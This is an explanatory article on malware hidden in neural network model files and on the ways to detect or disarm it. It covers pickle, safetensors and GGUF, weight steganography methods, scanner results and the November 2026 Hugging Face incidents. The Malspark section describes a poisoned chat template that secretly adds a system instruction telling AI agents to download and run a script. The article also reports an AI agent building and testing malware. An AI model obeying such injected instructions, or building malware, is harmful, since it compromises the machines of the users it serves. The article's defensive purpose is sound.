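# Malware hidden in neural network models: detecting it, or disarming every model without detection

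## What can be hidden in a model file, and the two ways to deal with it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers it learned in training. Anyone who trains a network can publish it as a file that others can run without repeating the training. Much of this sharing happens on model hubs, sites where anyone can publish and download models. One hub, Hugging Face, held 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, the day of the scan described in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). Few organisations can afford to train a large language model, so most developers start from someone else's file.

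A model file can carry malicious software. According to SRI's *A new security threat to AI models*, developers expected that a downloaded model might perform badly, but did not think of it as a serious security threat. Someone who receives models can either inspect each one and reject those that look infected, or treat every model as infected and alter it so that nobody can recover anything hidden inside. How well either method works depends on what a model file contains and where it has spare capacity.

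### The parts of a model file

Model file formats differ, but *Disarming Attacks Inside Neural Network Models* (Dubin, 2023) describes a common structure in which an outer wrapper with its own metadata contains the network's weights and a description of its architecture. Malicious content can be hidden in any of these parts.

A model file usually starts with a header that gives the loading program the position and size of everything else. The metadata includes the model's name, author, licence and vocabulary. Some models also come with program code, for instance to define an unusual architecture. Language models built for conversation also have a chat template, a short program in the templating language Jinja that turns the conversation so far into the exact text the model receives. The template is either inside the model file or in a small file next to it, depending on the format.

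The weights take up almost all the remaining space. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and one more number, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A neuron with *n* inputs therefore needs *n* + 1 numbers, and a layer of *m* such neurons needs *m*(*n* + 1). At four bytes per number, a layer of 4,096 neurons with 4,096 inputs each takes about 67 MB. AlexNet, an image classifier that is small by today's standards, has a layer of that size.

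Nobody can look at one of a model's millions of weights and say what it should be. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, write that weights are attractive for hiding data because they look close to random and a network tolerates errors in them.

### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Pickle is Python's standard format for saving objects. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default for weights saved with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order when it loads the file. Some of these instructions import a function and call it. Loading a stranger's pickle can therefore run the stranger's code before anyone uses the model.

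Hugging Face designed safetensors to remove that danger. According to its *Crate safetensors*, a safetensors file consists of eight bytes that give the length of the header, the header itself, and the weights. The header is structured plain text that lists each tensor (an array of weights) with its name, number format, dimensions and position in the file. It may also contain free text as metadata, but no code. The tensors must account for every byte after the header, so an attacker cannot hide a second file in a gap between them. PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code, and records that Hugging Face contributed the format to the Linux Foundation in March 2026. However, the loader does not check the values of the weights, so it does not detect a payload written into them.

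GGUF is a popular format for running language models on one's own computer, and it packs everything needed to run a model into a single file. It supports many kinds of quantised weights, which are rounded so that they can be stored in fewer bits. According to Hugging Face's *GGUF*, the memory this saves makes large models usable on local devices. Under the specification reproduced in Debian's *gguf.md*, the file starts with a header that lists named metadata entries, followed by a table of tensors, some padding, and the weights. The chat template is one of the metadata entries. Common programs for running GGUF models read only the byte ranges that the table points to, so the file can hold extra data at its end, as the malware that Düzgün found in November 2026 shows.

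### How much room the weights leave

Most of the research on hiding data in weights assumes 32-bit numbers. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and 23 hold the mantissa, the digits of the number. If *s* is the sign bit, *e* the exponent field and *m* the mantissa field read as a whole number, the value is

(−1)^*s* × (1 + *m*/2^23) × 2^(*e* − 127).

Dubin's example is a weight from a real model, 0.0078125, or 2^−7. Its sign bit is 0, its exponent field is 120 and its mantissa is all zeros. Changing the last bit adds 2^−30, slightly less than one billionth. The table shows the largest possible change to this weight from overwriting more of the low bits (the least significant binary digits). Its last column gives the space that the same number of bits per weight offers in the convolutional layers of ResNet-101, an image classifier with a file of about 170 MB, by Dubin's count.

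| Low bits overwritten | Share of the weight's 32 bits | Largest change to 0.0078125 | Space in ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 0.000000014 | 20 MB |
| 12 | 37.5% | 0.0000038 | 60 MB |
| 23 | 72% | 0.0078 (nearly doubles it) | 116 MB |

Changing a weight in its eighth decimal place makes no practical difference to a network's output, but doubling it may. When Dubin hid a real ransomware program in several image classifiers, overwriting four or twelve bits per weight usually caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. Overwriting all 23 did serious damage, though less to VGG16 than to the small network MobileNet, which it ruined. The size of the payload also matters. ResNet-101 lost no accuracy when the ransomware was replaced with a small malicious script, hidden in four bits per weight.

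A model with 16-bit weights has less room to hide data in each weight, since the standard 16-bit format has only ten mantissa bits. The large number of weights in a large language model makes up for much of that.

Several published families of methods use this slack. *StegoNet* (2020) proposed using a model's parameters to deliver malware. Its simplest method, low-bit substitution, replaces the low bits of the weights with the bits of the payload.

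A year later, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021), in *EvilModel*, hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB AlexNet and lost less than 1% of its accuracy. Their method overwrites three of a weight's four bytes, leaving only the sign and most of the exponent, so it changes more of each weight than low-bit substitution, with which it is often grouped. It relies on the network having more neurons than it needs. The embedding rate, the share of all the bits in a model's weights that hold hidden data, was about 21% in that AlexNet. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023) reports that later work by the same group reached slightly more than 48%.

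For a defender, the antivirus results in Wang and colleagues are as important as how much malware a model can hold. Their AlexNet experiments used eight known pieces of malware, which they checked with VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. At least half of the engines flagged each piece before it was embedded, but none flagged the infected models. Antivirus engines look largely for known sequences of bytes, and the malware's bytes were no longer adjacent once embedded.

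*MaleficNet* (Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues, 2022) uses a technique borrowed from radio. It spreads each bit of the payload over many weights as a very faint adjustment, rather than storing the bit in one place. It also adds an error-correcting code, which is redundancy that allows the data to be recovered after part of it is damaged. The longer follow-up, *Do You Trust Your Model?* (2024), claims that malware scanners cannot detect a payload hidden this way and that it withstands attempts to remove it, including pruning and retraining. If this holds, a defender cannot count on destroying the payload by changing a few weights.

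All of these are laboratory demonstrations. Wood and Stringer observe that real attacks through models have so far typically put the malicious part in code and data outside the weights, and the GGUF malware of November 2026 fits that pattern. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) adds that many of the older hiding methods are becoming less effective as the AI ecosystem matures. For now, a receiver is more likely to encounter malware around the weights than in them. If attackers did start hiding malware in the weights, ordinary scanners would be unlikely to detect it.

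### What an attack needs besides a payload

A payload in the weights does nothing by itself, because a computer running the model multiplies and adds the weights and does not execute them as instructions. Something has to extract the payload, turn it into executable code and run it, as a reader commented under Schneier on Security's *Hiding Malware in ML Models* (2021) when EvilModel came out.

So the attacker needs an extractor, separate code on the victim's machine that recovers the payload from the weights and starts it. Something must also trigger the extractor. Wang and colleagues assume that a receiving program is already on the target device and can either fetch the model itself or wait for an ordinary update to deliver it. The machine is therefore compromised before the model arrives, and the attacker uses the model to bring in larger tools without setting off an alarm. Wood and Stringer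 assume instead that a small routine runs when the victim loads the model, for example through a pickle or through code packaged with the weights. This case is more worrying for someone who downloads models, because one download delivers everything the attack needs.

The extractor need not look malicious. In Wood and Stringer's design, it consists of general operations on arrays of numbers and holds none of the payload's bytes, so a scanner that searches for known malware has little to match. But an attacker still has to supply this code and get it to run, and much of the research leaves out how. Wood and Stringer treat the trigger as outside their scope, and Dubin sets aside how an attacker would run the extraction. The large capacity figures show how much a model can carry, but they are little evidence of how easily an attacker could trigger the payload.

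For a defender the chain is good news, since breaking it anywhere stops the attack:

- Loading only formats without code, and refusing any code that comes with the model, takes away an extractor that travels with the file. It does nothing about one already on the machine.
- Damaging the payload works against both kinds of extractor, provided that the damage exceeds what any error correction can repair.
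- Limits on what the machine may run, such as isolating the process that loads the model, can stop the extractor or the payload from starting.

Dubin notes that an attacker can also use weights to smuggle stolen data out of an organisation. The extractor then runs on the attacker's own computer, so of these three measures, only damaging the hidden data before the model leaves would help.

Hidden payloads differ from backdoors, though the two are easily confused. A backdoored model has learned to behave as an attacker wants when a certain trigger appears in its input. For example, an image classifier might accept any face that wears a particular pair of glasses. The harm comes from the model's normal computation, without an extractor or a malicious program. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* similarly distinguishes attacks that aim to change a model's verdicts, which have had most of the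 academic attention, from the use of models to carry ordinary malware. A good disarming method preserves the model's behaviour, so it will usually preserve a backdoor too. A poisoned chat template falls between a hidden payload and a backdoor. It changes how the model behaves, but it is stored in the file as readable text, so a receiver can inspect or replace it without changing the weights.

### Detection and disarming

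Detection means sorting models into infected and clean. Outside the weights, this mostly means reading the file's structure and looking for code or data that should not be there. Checking the weights requires steganalysis, which tests data for signs that something is hidden in it. Steganalysis developed around images. *Stegomalware* (Chaganti, Ravi and colleagues, 2021), a survey of malware hidden in images, describes tests that look for the marks of known hiding tools and tests that look for unusual statistics. A small change to the image used as cover, or a more advanced hiding algorithm, can defeat the first kind.

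A detector can miss an infected model (a false negative) or raise a false alarm on a clean one (a false positive). The miss rate is the share of infected models that it passes as clean, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags as infected. Because nearly all models are clean, even a low false alarm rate can create a lot of work. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a company that checks 10,000 clean models has to investigate or throw away about 100 of them. Most detectors have a threshold, and adjusting it to lower one error rate raises the other, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

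Disarming alters or rebuilds every model file so that any payload in it no longer works, without first determining whether the file is infected. The security industry calls this content disarm and reconstruction (CDR). It predates the concern about models and became established with office documents and PDFs, in which attackers hide harmful scripts. The US National Security Agency published guidelines for cleaning PDFs and Microsoft's RTF documents. The usual argument for CDR is that detection misses some malware. *Open Image Content Disarm And Reconstruction* (Belkind, Dubin and Dvir, 2023) cites antivirus tests in which the best product caught 96.3% of malware, which would let 37 of every 1,000 malicious files through. That figure is for malware in general, and the results on VirusTotal suggest that a conventional scanner would do much worse on payloads inside weights.

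The closest precedent for disarming models is disarming images. Belkind and colleagues take a JPEG, extract its table of pixel colours and build a new image from that table alone. This discards the old metadata, the old header and anything appended to the file. Hidden data may remain in the pixels, so they also alter the pixels by shrinking the image to 97% of its size and enlarging it again, blurring and sharpening it slightly, and converting it to another format and back. A model file allows much the same treatment. The receiver can rebuild the file around the weights and then change the weights by amounts too small to matter to the user. In 2023 Dubin presented the first work to do this to a network's weights. Dubin argued that every model should go through the process because there is no definitive way to tell whether a model has been compromised.

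The drawbacks of disarming that Belkind and colleagues list for documents and images also apply to models. Disarming removes legitimate active content along with the harmful kind. It also causes difficulties with signed files. A publisher's signature on a model no longer matches once the weights have changed, so the receiver has to verify it before disarming. Defenders may never learn that someone attacked them, and a hiding place that the tool's designers did not know about may survive. Disarming is also unsuitable for program code, which tends to stop working when someone alters it, whereas a small error in a weight does no harm. Some models come with a Python script, which the receiver has to review or do without.

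A receiver can use both. Belkind and colleagues say one advantage of CDR is that it can be added to antivirus checks.

### Misses, cost and trust

Detection and disarming can be compared on three measures. The first is how much malware gets through, meaning the payloads that a detector misses or that still work after disarming. Tests of disarming have to include payloads with error correction, since these can survive intact when a method completely destroys more fragile ones.

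Detection and disarming differ in the computing time and staff time they require and in how they affect model quality. Detection leaves clean models unchanged, so most of the burden comes from false alarms, when someone has to investigate or give up a usable model. Disarming produces no false alarms, but it alters every clean model and may make it less accurate. Dubin warns that even a slight loss always has to be taken into account. A loss of a tenth of a percentage point may be fine for a chatbot but unacceptable for a medical classifier that someone has already validated.

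The last measure is what the receiver has to trust. Comparing a model with an original copy requires trusting the original. Rebuilding a file requires trusting the program that reads the suspect one, because if that program loads a pickle in the ordinary way, the attacker's code may run during the cleaning. Signatures help with part of this. Hugging Face points out that a signed upload guarantees where a file came from but doesn't guarantee that the file is safe.

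## Checking the file for code and stray data

Before loading a downloaded model, a receiver can search its files for known malware, read any pickle instructions without executing them, check that the declared data fills the file exactly, and read the templates and configuration files that come with the weights. These four checks leave the model unchanged, and most take seconds. None examines the values of the weights, so all four miss a payload written there.

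### Searching for known malware

An antivirus engine compares each file with a database of signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts have found in malicious programs. This catches a known program that an attacker has stored unchanged, such as an infected installer uploaded next to the weights. It can miss a program that is new, or a known one if the attacker has compressed it or scattered its bytes among the model's weights, as in the EvilModel experiments.

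According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file with the open-source antivirus engine ClamAV each time someone changes a repository, and warns users if any file looks unsafe. A missing badge does not mean that a file passed, because its scan may be pending or may have failed. Cisco supplies Hugging Face with an updated version of ClamAV that has detection rules for AI model files.

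Large files may get no antivirus scan. According to Hugging Face's documentation, as cited in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), the scan covers only files under 2 GB. A language model with nine billion weights takes about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight, so that limit would exclude many models people run at home.

### Reading pickle instructions without running them

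A scanner can decode the instructions in a pickle file and list the functions they would import and call, without calling any of them. It then checks the function names against a denylist or an allowlist. A denylist contains functions that a model should not need, such as those that run operating system commands, but it misses dangerous functions that nobody thought to include. An allowlist contains the functions that ordinary models need, and the scanner flags everything else, which raises false alarms on models built with less common libraries.

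A function's name often doesn't show whether its use is malicious. Many harmless YOLO object detectors use Python's standard `getattr` function, which fetches an object's attribute by name, but attackers can use it too. A scanner that checks only names has to flag both the harmless and the malicious uses, or neither.

Pickle files are still common enough to be a concern. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). The most popular of these files had 7.2 million downloads a month.

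Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 benign models and 92 malicious ones, including attacks designed to evade scanners.

| Scanner | Basis for its decision | Models it could not scan | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Mainly a denylist | 20.7% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 1.7% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 1.1% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
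| DITTO | How the model uses each function | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns count only the models that a scanner could read, which makes some scanners look better than they are. ModelScan passed seven malicious models as safe and, judging from its scores, could not read another nine. It therefore failed to detect 16 of the 92, or 17%. By the same calculation, PickleScan apparently could not read eight malicious models, despite its miss rate of zero. A receiver should treat a file that the scanner cannot read as having failed the check.

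DITTO gets its lower false alarm rate by looking at how a model uses each function. It lets the machine-learning framework find the pickle data as it would in normal use, then intercepts the data before Python runs any instructions. It simulates the routine instructions and records the sensitive ones without simulating them. It then drops the steps unconnected to anything sensitive, which shortens the record by almost 90% on average. A language model judges whether the remaining calls merely rebuild a network or do something else. DITTO takes about four seconds per model, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the other three.

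The receiver then has to rely on the language model's judgement, which varies from model to model. When Qin and colleagues replaced their default model with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, though these were demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO still caught the attack when Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test, but that is weak evidence that it would catch a determined attacker's attempt.

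### Misses and false alarms on real hub models

Benchmarks contain a much higher proportion of malware than a hub does, so the scan of Hugging Face in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) provides better evidence about real uploads. Their tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in isolation and records its requests to the operating system. It flags a model when those requests form a harmful sequence, such as reading a password file and then sending a similar amount of data over the network. The scan covered 105,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, two of which Ali and Case class as real-world malware.

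Ali and Case then ran four static scanners, which read files without running them, on the same 41 models. ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 are the models it had found. In a fairer test, they ran all the static scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected every model that any scanner flagged. Of the 565 flagged models, eight were malicious, or about 70 false alarms for every real case. ModelShield detected five of those eight.

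Ali and Case also tried 29 published variants of attacks meant to evade scanners. The static scanners detected between 9 and 19 of them, and ModelShield detected all 29.

Watching a model run can also miss malicious files. On an older collection of 252 clean and 84 malicious files, ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the malicious files. Most of these misses matter little, since 23 of the files ran without doing anything harmful, usually just printing a message. Nine others needed software or an operating system that the test machine lacked but a real victim might well have. ModelShield would also miss a payload that waits for a particular date or input. Ali and Case recommend using both methods. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, so a receiver with a few models to check can easily run it on all of them, provided that the machine is isolated and holds nothing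 valuable.

PickleScan's false alarm rate was 6% on this older collection, compared with 29% in the tests by Qin and colleagues. The scanner was much the same in both, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice of clean models. Receivers can estimate how many false alarms to expect by testing a scanner on the kinds of model they use.

A loader can also enforce an allowlist while it reads the file, refusing any call that is not on the list. PickleBall, which works out a separate allowlist for each machine-learning library, blocked all 84 malicious files in the older collection, but it also refused 51 of the 252 clean ones.

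### What the labels on Hugging Face mean

In 2026 someone browsing a model on Hugging Face can see results from several scanners:

- ClamAV looks for known malware in all kinds of files.
- PickleScan lists the functions that a pickle file imports.
- Guardian, from the security company Protect AI, looks for exploits in pickle files, in models saved with the Keras library and in some other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on it.
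- A scanner from the software company JFrog examines code inside models and tries to work out whether it is harmful. Hugging Face explains that such code is not always malicious.
- VirusTotal's results have appeared on file pages since October 2025, when VirusTotal (2025) announced the partnership.

The hub also scans for secrets, meaning passwords and access keys that publishers have uploaded by mistake. That mainly protects the publisher.

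The labels are a weak guide to which files are malicious and which are safe. Qin and colleagues looked up the hub's pickle results for the popular repositories in their survey. Only 21 files were labeled "unsafe", and manual inspection found all of them benign. Another 2,998, about a third of the files with a result, were labeled "caution". A further 685 pickle files had no valid result.

The partner scanners raise false alarms too. JFrog claims its technology reduced false positives by 96%, but this is the company's own figure. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested harmless Keras models containing a Lambda layer, a part of the network that can hold custom Python code. JFrog's scanner labelled them "Unsafe", and Protect AI's gave them a milder warning. Both companies may have changed their scanners since.

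People can still download a model after a hub has correctly flagged it as unsafe. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described one such model, which collected information about the victim's machine and opened connections to outside servers. A company that relies on the hub's scans therefore needs its own rule for handling flagged files.

### Accounting for every byte

A structural check ignores what the bytes look like and asks whether each of them belongs to something the file declares. In a safetensors file the sum is simple. If the header is *N* bytes long and the tensors have sizes *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the file must be exactly

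8 + *N* + (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …)

bytes long. The safetensors loader does this sum itself and refuses a file that is too long or too short.

GGUF loaders such as llama.cpp do not insist on this, so a separate tool has to check. Suppose that the weights begin at byte *D*, and that tensor *i* starts *oᵢ* bytes after that point and is *sᵢ* bytes long. The declared data ends at

*E* = *D* + the largest value of (*oᵢ* + *sᵢ*).

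If the file is *F* bytes long, *F* − *E* bytes are left over. A few may be padding, because GGUF aligns its data to fixed boundaries, but several megabytes need an explanation. A thorough tool also checks for gaps between tensors.

A tool can do the calculation from the first part of the file and its total length, without downloading gigabytes of weights.

An attacker can compress or encrypt a hidden program until no signature matches, but the program still takes up space that no tensor accounts for. The check also works on malware that nobody has seen before. However, it only covers positions and sizes, so anything inside a declared tensor passes. A harmful chat template also passes, because the metadata is a declared part of the file. Leftover bytes don't prove an attack, since a faulty conversion program could also leave them.

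### The Malspark scan of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who runs the security project Malspark, scanned all the public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them held GGUF models, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. These models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day.

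An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of them, on 22 and 24 November, and advertised both as "uncensored" language models. Each file contained the same 11.47 MB Windows trojan after the last tensor. The trojan gives someone else control of the computer. According to Cornelißen, it could read passwords saved in browsers, target cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

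The models loaded and answered normally. Faisal reports that neither antivirus engines nor pickle scanners flagged the live files in Düzgün's tests. The pickle scanners had no pickle data to check, because GGUF does not use that format. One of the two files contained a compressed copy of the trojan, and the compression removed every recognisable signature. The other contained an uncompressed copy followed by about half a megabyte of filler, so a tool that sampled only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. It is less clear why full antivirus engines missed the uncompressed copy, but the trojan may have been too new to have a signature, or the file too large to scan. Byte accounting would reveal both copies, because both files continue for megabytes past the end of their declared data.

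The trojan could not start on its own. On 26 November Mir2k replaced the chat templates in both models with ones containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command, which would unpack and start the trojan if the user ran it. Cornelißen points out that people who downloaded the models earlier also have the trojan on their disks, but without the template that activates it. Anyone who checked only the template on 24 November would have found nothing wrong.

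Hugging Face has since disabled all five repositories. Downloads had reached 2,807 by 28 November, according to Faisal. A day later, Cornelißen found one of the other account's models still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads. Nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected. Düzgün's headline gives a figure of more than 2,400 victims, but Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

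The figure of five models among 3.27 million repositories covers only malicious GGUF models that were online that day. After their first scan, Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August 2026 and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164, or about one in 2,100. Most of the 105 were not what they call real-world malware.

### Reading the chat template

The second account in the Malspark case, timdedid, published three copies of a small language model for people working in security. The files contained no hidden program, but when a user's message included a common phrase, the model's template added a false system instruction that the user could not see. The instruction told any AI agent able to run commands to download and run a script. This would work only if the model obeyed and the agent had the necessary permissions. Düzgün could not recover the script, so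 its purpose is unknown.

Düzgün notes that programs such as llama.cpp process templates in a restricted environment, which normally prevents a template from running commands itself. The danger in these attacks comes from text that the template adds to the conversation and that few users see. Concern about how little practitioners can see of what their models receive prompted Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey of templates in public GGUF files.

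Fortunately a template is short enough to read. An ordinary one arranges the messages, marks who wrote each of them, and perhaps adds a default instruction or a description of the available tools. A reviewer should be suspicious of:

- conditions that depend on particular words in the user's message
- web addresses or operating system commands
- instructions that tell the model to hide something or to add fixed text to its answers.

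A reviewer can also run sample conversations through the template and read the output. This would show an instruction that the template always adds, as in the Mir2k models. It could miss an instruction that the template adds only when a conversation contains a phrase the reviewer did not try, so it does not replace reading the template. If the original developer publishes a template for the same model, comparing the two is even quicker.

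For models in formats other than GGUF, scanning only the weights file will usually miss the template. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks GGUF files for suspicious templates and leftover bytes without running anything, and can rebuild a clean file. Cornelißen had not tested the tool and advises people to read its code first and run it in isolation.

### Checking the rest of the repository

A weights file can pass every check while a script next to it contains malicious code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) details 13 malicious or experimental repositories that JFrog discovered on Hugging Face on 24 November 2026, two days before Düzgün's scan. Two of the repositories were disguised as language models. Most of the others were tests, and two were set up to receive stolen data.

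The first fake model was presented as a version of Llama, a family of language models. Its configuration file directed the loading software to Python files written by the attacker. If the user had allowed the model to run its own code, those files would steal passwords and access keys from the machine. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template contained code meant to break out of its restricted environment. Current default settings would have stopped much of this. PyTorch has blocked such pickles by default since version 2.6, and Hugging Face's transformers library blocks the template attack, although some servers process templates without that protection.

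Five hours later the same account published a second model, which contained only code and configuration, with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning. Neither a pickle scanner nor an inspection of the weights would have had anything to check. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and tested the malware. JFrog learned so much about it because the agent's test run sent the agent's own access keys to a public repository. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

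An earlier case may have reached far more people. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. A loading script in the repository fetched a program that steals passwords from Windows machines. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the repository topped the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. Somebody probably inflated the download count to make the repository look trustworthy, so popularity is poor evidence that a model is safe.

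The receiver should list every file in the repository before loading any of them, and review every script and any configuration entry that points to a script. If nobody can review the code, it is safer to keep the loading software from running outside code, even though some models will not work without it.

A reviewer can also use the list of files to check that the model is really there. Ali and Case found a repository presented as a language model that should have had about 300 MB of weights. Its weights file was 10.2 kB and contained a command that gave an attacker remote access. The repository had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times, and none of the hub's scanners had detected it. Comparing the file's size with the number of weights in the configuration would have been enough to raise suspicion.

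These results apply only to the version checked. Mir2k changed its templates days after uploading the models, so a receiver should record the exact version and a cryptographic hash of each file, and repeat the checks whenever either changes.

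## Testing the weights for hidden data

Checks on the file don't detect a payload hidden in the values of the weights. Weight steganalysis instead looks for traces that hidden data leaves in those values. Nobody knows what any single weight should be, so a detector has to learn from examples how clean and altered weights differ overall.

The published detectors work well when someone has overwritten a large share of the bits in every weight of a 32-bit image classifier. There is little evidence that they would find a payload of ordinary size, and almost none that they work on language models.

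### How to build a detector

The steps below broadly follow the method that Gilkarov and Dubin introduced in *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks* (2023) and later refined.

1. Collect clean models, preferably straight from their developers. An infected model in this collection would teach the detector to accept infected models.
2. Make altered copies by overwriting a chosen number of low bits with other data. Random bytes are safer to handle than malware, and they resemble an encrypted payload.
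3. Turn the weights into features, meaning a fixed-length set of numbers that a classifier can take as input. This is difficult because models range from thousands of weights to billions.
4. Train a classifier to tell the features of clean models from those of altered copies.
5. Test the classifier on models it has not seen, including architectures that were missing from the training set. A clean model and its altered copies should all go into the training set or all into the test set.

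Detection gets harder as fewer bits of each weight are overwritten, partly because many weights then do not change at all and the rest change very little. A payload bit has about an even chance of matching the bit it replaces, so if the payload takes up *x* bits of each weight, about one weight in 2^*x* keeps its original value. That is half of the weights when *x* is 1, and one in 256 when *x* is 8. Gilkarov and Dubin counted the unchanged weights in their altered models and found roughly this pattern.

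### The embedding rate

Results depend heavily on how much hidden data a model holds. If the payload has *b* bits, and the model has *n* weights of *s* bits each, the embedding rate is

*R* = *b* / (*n* × *s*).

In most published tests, the researchers fill the whole model. They overwrite the same number of low bits, *x*, in every weight, repeating the payload until there is no room left. Then *b* = *n* × *x*, and the formula becomes

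*R* = *x* / *s*.

Filling eight bits of every 32-bit weight therefore gives an embedding rate of 25%. Filling all 23 mantissa bits gives 72%, the maximum without changing the sign or exponent.

Embedding rates are hard to compare across number formats. Filling the lowest eight bits of a 32-bit weight and filling the lowest bit of a 4-bit weight both give a rate of 25%, but the second can change the weight's value far more.

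### The 2023 detectors

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Steganalysis of neural networks based on parameter statistical bias*, argued that the hiding methods of the time inevitably skewed the statistics of the weights, and proposed tests for this. Tang, Wang and Zhang proposed another method in May 2023, in *Steganalysis of Neural Networks Based on Symmetric Histogram Distribution*. Gilkarov and Dubin describe their 2023 paper, published in a journal in 2024, as the first steganalysis of AI models, although both of these detectors came earlier. Their experiments are useful because they cover every number of low bits from 1 to 23.

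They worked with four large groups of very small image classifiers. All the networks in a group had the same architecture and had learned from the same set of images. They tried three kinds of features:

- the weights themselves
- the reconstruction loss, which measures how badly a second network, trained to compress and rebuild the weights of clean models, rebuilds the weights of the suspect one
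- the gradients, which are the adjustments that the usual training procedure would make to the network when its input is all zeros.

The weights themselves worked best. The table gives the accuracy of the better classifier that used them, as a range across the four groups.

| Low bits filled | Embedding rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20–23 | 63–72% | 100% |
| 19 | 59% | 99–100% |
| 18 | 56% | 86–100% |
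| 17 | 53% | 39–93% |
| 16 | 50% | 16–47% |
| 1–8 | 3–25% | 11–15% |

The detectors in the bottom rows scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, given that half of the test models were clean. Gilkarov and Dubin do not explain why. A likely cause is how they split the models, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. If they drew the models at random, about 80% of the test models had a nearly identical version in the training set with the opposite label. A classifier that had memorised those versions would get all of these test models wrong and guess on the rest, for an accuracy of 10%. Another of their classifiers, a random forest, scored between 10% and 13% when the payload filled eight bits or fewer, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, the low scores show only that the classifiers could not tell a clean model from its altered copy.

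The 2023 detectors also worked best on large alterations, which an attacker has the least reason to make. Gilkarov and Dubin's next paper, *Model X-Ray* (2024), measured how filling the low bits of the weights affects 20 popular image classifiers. At 16 bits, none lost more than one percentage point of accuracy. At 20 bits, MobileNetV2 fell from 71% to 29%, though ResNet50 lost only four points. At 23 bits, all 20 were useless. An attacker who wants the model to keep working would therefore probably stay at or below 16 bits, where the 2023 detectors failed.

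The method is also impractical for large language models, because no one could gather thousands of independently trained copies of one. By Gilkarov and Dubin's later count, it needed about 40,000 models for training. They had hoped to build one detector for all architectures, but this did not work well, so they used a separate one for each. They could do that because each network had only about 2,000 weights, too few to hold more than 6 kB of hidden data.

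They also tried a method that learns only from clean models. It flags any model whose reconstruction loss exceeds a threshold set slightly above the clean models' average. This could in principle catch hiding methods that nobody has seen before, but its accuracy was only 80% to 89% when the payload filled all 23 mantissa bits, and it soon became useless as the payload filled fewer bits.

### Model X-Ray

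Model X-Ray's detector needs only six training models, three clean and three infected. Gilkarov and Dubin turned each model into a picture so they could use techniques for classifying images from very few examples. They prefer detection to disarming partly because it leaves clean models unchanged.

To make the picture, the program splits every 32-bit weight into its four bytes. The first byte holds the sign and most of the exponent. The second holds the last exponent bit and the seven highest mantissa bits, and the other two hold the rest of the mantissa. Each byte, a number from 0 to 255, sets the brightness of one pixel. The program arranges all the first bytes in a square, does the same with the second, third and fourth bytes, and joins the four squares into one grey image. It then resizes the image to 100 × 100 or 256 × 256 pixels, depending on the network that examines it. Data hidden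 in the low bits appears mainly in the fourth square, and also in the third if it uses more than eight bits per weight.

A small neural network then converts each image into a list of numbers, which can be thought of as a position in space. During training the network sees images in threes, two from one class and one from the other. It learns to place the two close together and the third far away. Once training is over, the program averages the positions of the three clean models to get one central point, or centroid, and does the same for the three infected models. If *f*(*I*) is the position of a new model's image, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the clean and infected centroids, the program labels the model infected when

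‖*f*(*I*) − *c*₁‖ < ‖*f*(*I*) − *c*₀‖.

The new model gets the label of the nearer centroid. Gilkarov and Dubin also tried giving it the label of the nearest training model, which produced similar results but was less stable in one experiment.

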